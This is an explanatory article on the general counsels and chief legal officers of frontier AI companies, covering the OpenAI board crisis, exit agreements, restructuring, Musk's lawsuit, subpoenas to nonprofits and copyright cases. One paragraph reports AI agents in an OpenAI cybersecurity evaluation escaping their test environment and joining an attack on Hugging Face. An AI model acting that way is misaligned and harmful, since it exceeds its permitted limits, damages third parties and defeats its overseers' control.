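# General counsels and chief legal officers of the frontier AI companies

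## What a legal chief does and who holds the posts

A company's general counsel is the lawyer who runs its legal department. The general counsel is the most senior lawyer in some companies, while others have a chief legal officer, an executive with a wider brief, who ranks above the general counsel. "Legal chief" here means whoever holds the top legal post. The leading developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Since 2023 their lawyers have dealt with a contest for control of OpenAI, a run of copyright suits and the first laws aimed at frontier AI.

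### The work

Much of the job is giving advice that outsiders never see. Before a launch, the legal department reviews the sources of the training data, the terms of service and the legal requirements in each market. It also negotiates the contracts behind the product. When xAI agreed in November 2025 to build a data centre with Humain, a Saudi AI company, xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, and his counterpart at Humain led the legal work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's Boring Company, xAI Get In-House Legal Overhaul* (2025).

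A legal chief's advice sometimes comes late. In May 2026 Burnham told xAI staff to limit their dealings with Cursor, a maker of coding software, to what a technical partnership required, because xAI's parent company, SpaceX, might buy Cursor. US antitrust law forbids "gun-jumping", in which two companies begin to act as one before their merger has cleared. The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees* noted that Cursor's people had already been working in xAI's offices for weeks. SpaceX later bought Cursor.

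Litigation is the more visible part of the job. Legal chiefs choose outside law firms, set the strategy and recommend which claims to settle, but they seldom argue cases themselves. If a company faces many lawsuits, a deputy may manage them day to day. Bloomberg Law's *'Supercool': OpenAI's New Top Lawyer Preps to Face Novel Issues* (2023) reported that OpenAI hired Renny Hwang from Google to oversee litigation in July 2023, the month Che Chang took over as general counsel. Legal chiefs also spend time dealing with regulators. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's handling of data, and Legal Dive noted that Ben Rossen, a former lawyer at the agency, had joined Chang's department.

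The legal chief also serves the board of directors by drafting resolutions, keeping the record of decisions, and warning directors about conflicts of interest. An initial public offering requires all of this work at once, because the company must disclose its risks and structure and can face liability for misstatements.

A head of global affairs, by contrast, deals with governments and public policy. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that Anthropic gave this post to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on 4 August 2026. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, but Anthropic described the job as covering policy, international engagement and government relationships, with no mention of lawsuits or contracts. At Google, Kent Walker has been president of global affairs and chief legal officer at the same time, so the person who negotiates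 with governments also manages the lawyers who know the company's legal exposure. Combining the posts also requires care over attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence but generally does not cover lobbying plans or business advice merely because a lawyer wrote them.

### The client is the company

A legal chief works with the chief executive every day, and the chief executive can often dismiss the legal chief, but the legal chief's client is the company. The American Bar Association sets this out in Rule 1.13 of its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. If the company's interests and an executive's diverge, the lawyer must make clear to the executive that the company is the client. Attorney-client privilege also belongs to the company. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the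 US Supreme Court held that control of a company's privilege passes to new management along with control of the company, so an executive who loses control of the company may also lose the power to keep legal advice from their time in charge secret.

Rule 1.13 also requires the lawyer to act in the organisation's best interest when the lawyer knows that someone in the organisation is breaking a legal obligation to it, or is breaking the law in a way that others might attribute to it. The duty applies only if substantial injury to the organisation is likely. Unless the lawyer reasonably believes that it is unnecessary, the lawyer must take the matter to a higher authority in the organisation and, if it is grave enough, to the highest one, normally the board.

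If the board does nothing about a clear violation of law, the Model Rule permits but does not require the lawyer to disclose confidential information outside the company. The lawyer must reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury, and may disclose only what is necessary to prevent that injury. The permission does not extend to a lawyer whom the company has engaged to investigate or defend the alleged violation.

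California keeps the lawyer's duty to report to the board but removes the permission to report outside the company. Its Rule 1.13 forbids a lawyer who is reporting up to reveal the client's confidences, so if the board does not act, the lawyer's remaining option may be to resign. A separate California rule allows disclosure to prevent a crime that the lawyer reasonably believes is likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. The equivalent exception in the Model Rules does not require a crime. These differences matter because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California.

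The duty in both versions of Rule 1.13 depends on a breach of law or legal duty and on harm to the organisation. A legal chief who thought a model was dangerous to the public but lawful to release would have no duty under this rule to tell the board. A lawyer may still raise the concern as part of ordinary advice, and a good one probably would.

Companies that sell shares to the public are also subject to a federal rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation of securities law must normally report it to the chief legal officer, who must investigate and, unless the report proves unfounded, try to secure a proper response. If none comes, the lawyer takes the matter to the board or one of its committees. The rule also allows some disclosure to the Commission without the company's consent, and how this fits with California's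 stricter duty of confidence is still disputed. The rule recently became important for the legal departments of Anthropic and SpaceX, which both went public in 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June.

The highest authority to which a company's lawyer can report depends on the company's structure. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that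 a company owned by the co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it, so a lawyer reporting to the board would reach two of the company's top executives as well as directors whom the trust can replace.

The other labs are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which is part of Alphabet. AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu was taking over as DeepMind's head in August 2026. xAI has belonged to SpaceX, a Texas corporation, since February 2026. Microsoft and Meta are ordinary listed corporations that develop AI internally. Lawyers in any of these labs can take a concern no higher than the parent company's board,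 which has many other matters to oversee.

### Who holds the posts

Jason Kwon became OpenAI's general counsel in 2021 and held the post when ChatGPT launched. When he became chief strategy officer in 2023, the company promoted his deputy, Chang, to succeed him. Chang had earlier led the legal team for Amazon's cloud machine-learning business. Both men had trained at the law firm Goodwin Procter at about the same time.

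Anthropic has reshuffled its top lawyers twice in a year. In August 2025 it hired Jeff Bleich, a litigator and former ambassador to Australia, as general counsel. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm's Funding Push* (2025) reported that he answered to his predecessor, Brian Israel, who had moved up to chief legal officer. According to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*, Bleich became an international special envoy a year later, and Elena Leichty, an associate general counsel since 2023, replaced him. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* described Bleich's new work as coordinating with governments abroad. Anthropic's share filing of 26 October 2026 lists Israel first among its in-house contacts, ahead of Leichty. This is good evidence that he was still at the company, but weaker evidence that he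 was still chief legal officer, because the filing gives no titles.

At Google DeepMind, Tom Lue was general counsel and head of governance before he became vice president of frontier AI global affairs. Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography, puts the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams under him in the newer role and names no successor as general counsel. Its list of teams may be out of date, because DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on responsible AI would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September. Some employees feared that the team would lose its independence by being closer to the company's lobbyists.

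Halimah DeLaine Prado became general counsel in Google's main legal department in 2020, under Walker. Microsoft has a similar arrangement. Brad Smith, its general counsel from 2002, became president in 2015 and continued to oversee legal affairs. Hossein Nowbar was chief legal officer under him in 2023.

Meta's legal chief, Jennifer Newstead, left to become Apple's general counsel on 1 March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Taps Meta Lawyer as General Counsel in Latest Shake-Up*, December 2025). Her successor, C.J. Mahoney, came from Microsoft and started on 7 January, reporting directly to Mark Zuckerberg (Singh, *Meta names Microsoft's Mahoney as chief legal officer*).

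xAI's merger with SpaceX has made it unclear whether Burnham reports to a lawyer, a business executive or Musk himself. Burnham was already general counsel of both xAI and X, Musk's social media company, at the time of the merger, and he still held the xAI post in May 2026. A guide to SpaceX's leadership that MEXC reposted says that SpaceX executives formally oversee xAI and that a longtime general counsel is retiring with no named successor, but a repost is a weak source. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two in-house contacts, neither of them Burnham.

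These titles go out of date quickly, so the table gives the latest dated evidence for each. A dash means the reporting line is not established.

| Company | Lawyer | Post and dates | Reports or reported to | Earlier posts | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jason Kwon | General counsel, 2021 to July 2023; then chief strategy officer | — | General counsel of ZeroDown and of Y Combinator's Continuity fund | 2023 |
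| OpenAI | Che Chang | General counsel from July 2023 | — | Amazon Web Services; deputy general counsel of OpenAI | August 2023 |
| Anthropic | Brian Israel | General counsel until 2025; then chief legal officer | — | US State Department; Planetary Resources | October 2026, title not given |
| Anthropic | Jeff Bleich | General counsel, August 2025 to August 2026; then international special envoy | Israel, as general counsel | White House; ambassador to Australia; Cruise | August 2026 |
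| Anthropic | Elena Leichty | General counsel from August 2026 | — | Associate general counsel of Anthropic | October 2026, title not given |
| Google DeepMind | Tom Lue | General counsel and head of governance; then vice president of frontier AI global affairs | — | Justice Department; White House budget office; Waymo | Undated biography |
| Google | Kent Walker | General counsel from 2006; head of global affairs from 2018 | Sundar Pichai | Federal prosecutor; eBay | 2025 |
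| Google | Halimah DeLaine Prado | General counsel from 2020 | Walker | Google's legal department, from 2006 | 2023 |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith | General counsel from 2002; president from 2015; also vice chair from 2021 | Satya Nadella | Covington & Burling | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Hossein Nowbar | Chief legal officer in 2023 | Smith | Microsoft's legal department | September 2023 |
| Meta | Jennifer Newstead | Top lawyer from 2019 to early 2026 | — | Legal adviser of the State Department | Left for Apple, March 2026 |
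| Meta | C.J. Mahoney | Chief legal officer from January 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg | Deputy US trade representative; Microsoft | January 2026 |
| xAI | Robert Keele | Head of legal, May 2024 to August 2025 | — | Airbus's Silicon Valley incubator | Left August 2025 |
| xAI | Lily Lim | Head of legal from August 2025, for a few months | — | NASA engineer; ServiceNow; Fortive | Left by late 2025 |
| xAI | James Burnham | General counsel from November 2025 | — | Justice Department; White House; Department of Government Efficiency | May 2026 |

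Turnover is fastest at xAI, which had three legal chiefs in eighteen months. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025) quoted Keele as saying that he wanted to see more of his two toddlers and that there was "daylight between our worldviews". Lim wrote that she had worked more than 100 hours a week. At least half a dozen other lawyers left in the same months, as xAI prepared to join X's larger legal department, so reorganisation explains some of the losses. But the pattern predates xAI. Law360's *Elon Musk AI Startup Taps Legal Chief Who Knows Aerospace* counted more than half a dozen former legal chiefs at Tesla, Musk's car company, though Tesla's current one has stayed since 2023. Anthropic has also changed legal chiefs, but Israel and Bleich both moved to other work inside the company, which kept their knowledge of past decisions.

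The other pattern is movement between government and the companies. Israel and Newstead came from the State Department, Lue from the Justice Department and the White House budget office, and Mahoney from the first Trump administration's trade office. Burnham spent six months as general counsel of the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's cost-cutting body within the second Trump administration, and the Federalist Society's *James M. Burnham* credits him with designing its legal structure. The companies have a sound reason to hire such people, who know how agencies make decisions and which arguments persuade them. Critics of the revolving door worry that officials may go easy on a future employer, or that former colleagues will give a company a hearing its rivals cannot get. Professional rules address only part of this concern. They generally bar a former government lawyer from taking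 on a particular matter he or she handled in office, unless the agency consents, but they don't bar general policy work.

xAI and Meta each chose a veteran of a Trump administration within about seven weeks, during Trump's second term, which suggests that politics may have played a part. Zuckerberg cited Mahoney's legal expertise, passion for the technology and insight into "global regulatory challenges", which neither confirms that reading nor rules it out. Bleich, who served in Barack Obama's White House, joined Anthropic during the same term. Bleich, Lue and Walker have also each moved, within their companies, from general counsel to a post that deals with governments.

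## The fight over who controls OpenAI and who may criticise it

Jason Kwon had been OpenAI's chief strategy officer for about four months when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Che Chang ran the legal department by then, but Kwon still argued the company's case to its directors and later to its critics.

### The board's removal of Altman

The directors sat on the board of a nonprofit. Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded OpenAI as a charity in 2015, and the charity kept control of the for-profit subsidiary it set up in 2019 to raise money. The directors therefore had no shareholders to answer to. Their mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work better than people can, benefits all of humanity.

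The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The next day Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told staff that the mission had required the removal. Some employees took him to mean that Altman was developing the technology too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices. Helen Toner, another director, later said that the issue was trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Former directors testified to much the same in 2026, describing a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This justification is narrower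 than Sutskever's and easier to defend, because directors can't supervise a chief executive if they can't rely on what he tells them, whatever the mission is.

Kwon wanted Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that he told staff in a memo on the Saturday night that OpenAI was "optimistic" about the return of Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. That December, The New York Times reported that Kwon had accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties, their legal obligations of care and loyalty, and told them that letting the company die could not be their duty. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

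Toner has also said that an OpenAI lawyer warned her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately, because the firing might cause the company to collapse. She did not name the lawyer, who could have been Kwon, Chang or one of their colleagues.

Each side had some legal support. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, noted that Delaware courts hold nonprofit directors to the same standards as directors of ordinary companies. But OpenAI had said publicly that its for-profit arm's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of its Charter, the statement of principles that contains the mission. Kwon therefore had to connect the company's survival to the mission, and he had a good argument for doing so. Nearly all the staff were threatening to quit, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had offered to hire them. If they had moved there, they would have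 built the same technology without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

The directors could answer that their control over a chief executive meant little if they could not dismiss him. Delaware judges also give directors wide latitude over decisions made in good faith and with adequate information, so the warning to Toner looks overstated. The board's weakness was that it had no convincing public explanation ready and seems to have misjudged how the staff would react. Altman returned within days, and Toner and fellow director Tasha McCauley left the board.

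### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to accept a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Companies often pay departing staff to accept such a clause, but OpenAI made acceptance a condition of keeping pay its staff had already earned.

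Start-up employees take part of their pay as equity, which "vests", or becomes theirs, over time. OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity, and the release contained the non-disparagement clause. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide. Anyone who refused could lose equity that might be worth millions of dollars. Business Insider quoted Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

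Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". He added that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. But the papers he had signed to set up the holding company for staff equity gave the company sweeping power to take equity back. They were dated 10 April 2023, when Kwon was general counsel. Gizmodo also reported that the signatures of Kwon, Altman and Diane Yoon, the former head of personnel, appeared on some of the papers with clawback terms, and that Lightcap had signed the nondisclosure agreement. The date of the letter that Kwon signed is less clear, so he may have signed it before or after he left the general counsel's post.

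Kwon told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He added, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me."

He became general counsel only in 2021 and inherited the provision, which helps his case a little. But his department was responsible for reviewing such terms for the next two years, and the holding company's papers date from that period. Executives do sign standard letters without reading them closely, but this one stated plainly what a departing employee would lose. In his message, he accepted blame for the delay in finding the term but did not say who had wanted it.

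OpenAI then said that it would not cancel the vested equity of people who declined to sign, and released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. It never carried out the threat, but that is a weaker defence than it sounds, because such a threat works by getting people to sign. At least one departing employee, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign.

### The restructuring and its conditions

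OpenAI's structure still limited what investors could earn, and by 2025 the company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Altman has argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Twelve former employees disagreed, and in April 2025 they asked, through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They accused the company of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it, Fortune (2025) reported.

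The critics also had a legal worry. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast pointed out that only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and they rarely complain that a company has favoured them too much. No court had ever held such a company to account for this neglect. The mission would bind OpenAI after the change only if someone wrote it down as an obligation that others could enforce.

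The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the change, has tracked them. On questions of safety and security, the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit alone appoints those directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission and give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. It is unclear how much of this Kwon or Chang negotiated.

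Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment found some signs of compliance. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, had testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

The rest of the assessment was mostly critical. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and after ten months it had not done so. The coalition found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money.

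Its main evidence was an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. These were decisions about safety and security, over which the nonprofit kept final authority. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs, so the incident shows a failure at the company but not that the directors broke the agreements.

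### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026), and the trial opened in Oakland that April.

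Musk had given $38 million to OpenAI, a charity, and said Altman had assured him that it would remain one. His lawyers argued that from 2019 OpenAI moved staff and intellectual property into its for-profit arm until the nonprofit was a "shell", and that it gave up its commitments to safety and to sharing its technology openly after Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. "It's not OK to steal a charity," Musk told the jury, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

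OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk's money came without conditions. They said Musk had supported a for-profit arm as long as he controlled it, and was now trying to damage a competitor of xAI. Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla.

Microsoft tried to stay out of the dispute. Musk argued that Microsoft was liable because its investments had helped OpenAI abandon its purpose. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never contacted him to object that the investments broke any special terms, according to Quartz (2026). His testimony helped both defendants, because Musk's long silence also bore on the question that decided the case.

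The question was when the time limit for Musk's suit began to run. The law gave him three years to sue from when he knew, or reasonably should have known, about the conduct he complained of. He sued in 2024, so he was too late if he had good reason to suspect a breach before 2021. The founders had discussed a for-profit arm in 2017, and in 2018 Altman sent Musk documents about raising billions of dollars through one, according to Al Jazeera's *Musk vs Altman*. OpenAI created the subsidiary in 2019. If the three years began then, they ended in 2022. Musk said his concerns became definite only in 2023, with Microsoft's large investment, which would have given him until 2026.

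On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims against Microsoft too. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. No court has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman broke it.

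The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He is right that the verdict did not clear OpenAI on the merits, but he faces a hard appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested as much when she said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The question of when a person should have known something is largely one of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

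Outside lawyers led by William Savitt defended OpenAI at trial. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Toner testified, but Kwon and Chang apparently did not. Privilege would have covered much of what Chang could have told the jury, but less of what Kwon did after he left the general counsel's post.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI also sent subpoenas to organisations that were not parties to the lawsuit. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving one, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). A third-party subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone outside the case. A lawyer for either side can issue one without asking the judge first, and the recipient must then comply, object or go to court.

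One was Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI. The bill was still before the legislature when a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. Another was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. The watchdog had taken no part in the case but had organised an open letter about the restructuring.

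Kwon defended the subpoenas himself after Calvin described his experience on X. He wrote that OpenAI was fighting a rival who wanted to harm it for his own gain, and that Encode, "whose funding has not been fully disclosed", had quickly taken that rival's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that the deputy who served Calvin had phoned him beforehand to arrange a time.

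The suspicion behind this was reasonable. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025 and had reportedly tried to bring Mark Zuckerberg into the bid. He had also given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven recipients, so there was some basis for asking about his money in at least that case. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, later argued that the public should know whether the groups' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, The Decoder reported.

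The recipients objected mainly to OpenAI's requests for information beyond whether Musk funded them. Johnston wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). His group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

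Kwon published the list of requests to Encode so that people could judge its focus. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, is hostile to OpenAI but reproduces all nine requests. Most concern Musk or his bid. The fifth is for the identities of all of Encode's funders and the amounts they gave, and the sixth is for every document about OpenAI's governance. The seventh is for all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentions Musk only as an example of what this would include.

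Kwon answered that "all" is standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. He added that the subpoena to Johnston did not mention the bill and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. The standard language explains why the request was so broad, but a lawyer looking for Musk's money had no need to ask about a state bill unless Musk was involved in it. OpenAI also asked at least one group besides Encode about legislation. Field reported that its subpoena to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology requested documents on SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, and on a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

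James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field he found it hard to see how the funding question was relevant to Musk's lawsuit. He also said small groups would run up large legal bills whether they complied or fought. Encode, which found lawyers who worked for free, objected and handed over nothing. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover his organisation, and that at least one did so because of the dispute.

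No judge appears to have ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits, but a court did limit its inquiries into some of the same subjects. In August 2025 a magistrate judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the court then blocked further inquiry, for the time being, into Musk's bid and any role Meta had played in it. Several of OpenAI's requests to Encode covered those subjects. By October, Kwon was writing that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

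The objection hardest for Kwon to dismiss came from a colleague, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Achiam accepted that Musk was "certainly out to get us". But he wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that the subpoenas did not seem great and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He also brought up the exit agreements and warned that abuses of power grow out of many borderline choices that nobody challenges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI kept him on, and Local News Matters reported that he testified at the 2026 trial as its "chief futurist".

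### The company's interests and its mission

A company's lawyers must serve the organisation, but what that requires is less clear than usual at OpenAI, which has promised to put its mission first. Kwon's position implies that the mission depends on the company, so a lawyer who keeps OpenAI alive and fends off Musk is serving both. Toner and Calvin think the company's interests can conflict with the mission, and do when the company resists a board or a critic trying to hold it to its purpose.

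Internal records could show who was right in particular cases. The useful ones would be the 2019 drafts of the exit agreements, any advice the legal department gave when the holding company adopted its papers in 2023, and the instructions to the outside law firm about the subpoenas. Kwon's account holds up fairly well if the firm took the request about SB 53 from a template, and Calvin's does if someone who worked on policy at OpenAI asked for it. A magistrate judge has ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's firing in 2023, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Such an order would not normally cover legal advice unless OpenAI waived its privilege.

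Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. If the board relies on the company's legal department, the directors who are supposed to be able to halt a release would get advice on that power from lawyers who work for the business they oversee.

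## Lawsuits over training data, competition and harm

OpenAI faced its first wave of copyright suits in 2023, the same year as its boardroom crisis. Authors and The New York Times filed six in about six months. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025), Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, remembered "trying to survive and keep our head above water". Copyright owners have since brought dozens of similar cases against technology companies.

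### The fair use argument

A company trains a language model by copying a vast amount of text and adjusting the model until it predicts that text well. Copyright normally lets an author forbid copying, so the companies rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the work's market. They view a use more favorably if it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

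The companies argue that a model learns grammar, facts and style, none of which copyright protects, and that no reader sees the training copies. Authors have never been able to charge people for what they learn from a book. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of books without permission to build a search tool. The companies say training is at least as transformative. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) noted that OpenAI and Meta have also argued that AI needs unlicensed material to work.

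Authors and publishers answer that Google's tool helped readers find books, whereas a chatbot can write something to read instead. They add that the companies copy whole works for profit and already pay some publishers for licences, so unlicensed copying deprives other owners of a fee. They also argue market dilution, meaning that a model can produce competing books and articles so cheaply that it shrinks the market for human work, even if it never repeats a sentence.

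In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about market dilution, the harm to original works from competing works that a model generates. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found Anthropic's use of books for training highly transformative. He compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to too many books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person quickly produce countless competing works. Chhabria's view better fits the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work, since large numbers of cheap substitutes could plainly damage that market. But the appeals courts may not follow him, because earlier courts had mostly looked for copies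 that replaced a particular work.

### Three companies, three courses

Meta won before Chhabria while Jennifer Newstead was its legal chief, but on a narrow record. The thirteen authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of dilution, the argument he thought most promising. He wrote that they "made the wrong arguments" and that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Because the case was not a class action, all other authors could still sue Meta. Chhabria also left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

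Anthropic won a broader ruling on training but lost on how it had obtained some of the books. According to the Authors Guild, it had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and scanned millions more that it had bought in print, to build a "central library". Alsup allowed the scans but not the pirated copies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) quotes his view that piracy of books that were on sale was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", whatever the later use. He did not have to rest the decision on that view, because Anthropic had kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them. Anthropic settled before the trial on damages, which was due in December 2025.

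OpenAI has kept fighting the lawsuits under Chang. Microsoft is a co-defendant because it funded OpenAI and built products on its models. Their main cases are in New York before Judge Sidney Stein. In September 2023, Brad Smith and Hossein Nowbar announced that Microsoft would defend commercial customers if copyright owners sued them over the output of its Copilot assistants, and would pay any judgment if the customers had used its safeguards.

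OpenAI insists that training is fair use, but it has also signed licensing deals with The Washington Post, Shutterstock and others. The deals are a sensible precaution, but they give the company's opponents evidence that a market for licences exists.

The main case against Google is a proposed class action in California over the text and images it used to train its models. When the first version was filed in July 2023, Halimah DeLaine Prado said that "American law supports using public information to create new beneficial uses". Her statement does not address the problem that a public work can still be under copyright.

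### Why Anthropic settled

Copyright owners who registered their works in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning that the infringer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. Anthropic's settlement covered more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). At trial, damages for the same number of works could have been much lower or much higher.

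| Average payment per work | What it represents | Total for 482,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary statutory minimum | $0.36 billion |
| About $3,100 | The settlement, before lawyers' fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum without wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

If Anthropic's lawyers were certain that it would have to pay at least the minimum damages, a chance of about one in sixty that the jury would award the maximum would make the expected cost of a trial equal to the settlement. The jury was also going to hear that Anthropic had taken millions of books from pirate sites and kept them, so there was a serious risk that it would find the infringement wilful.

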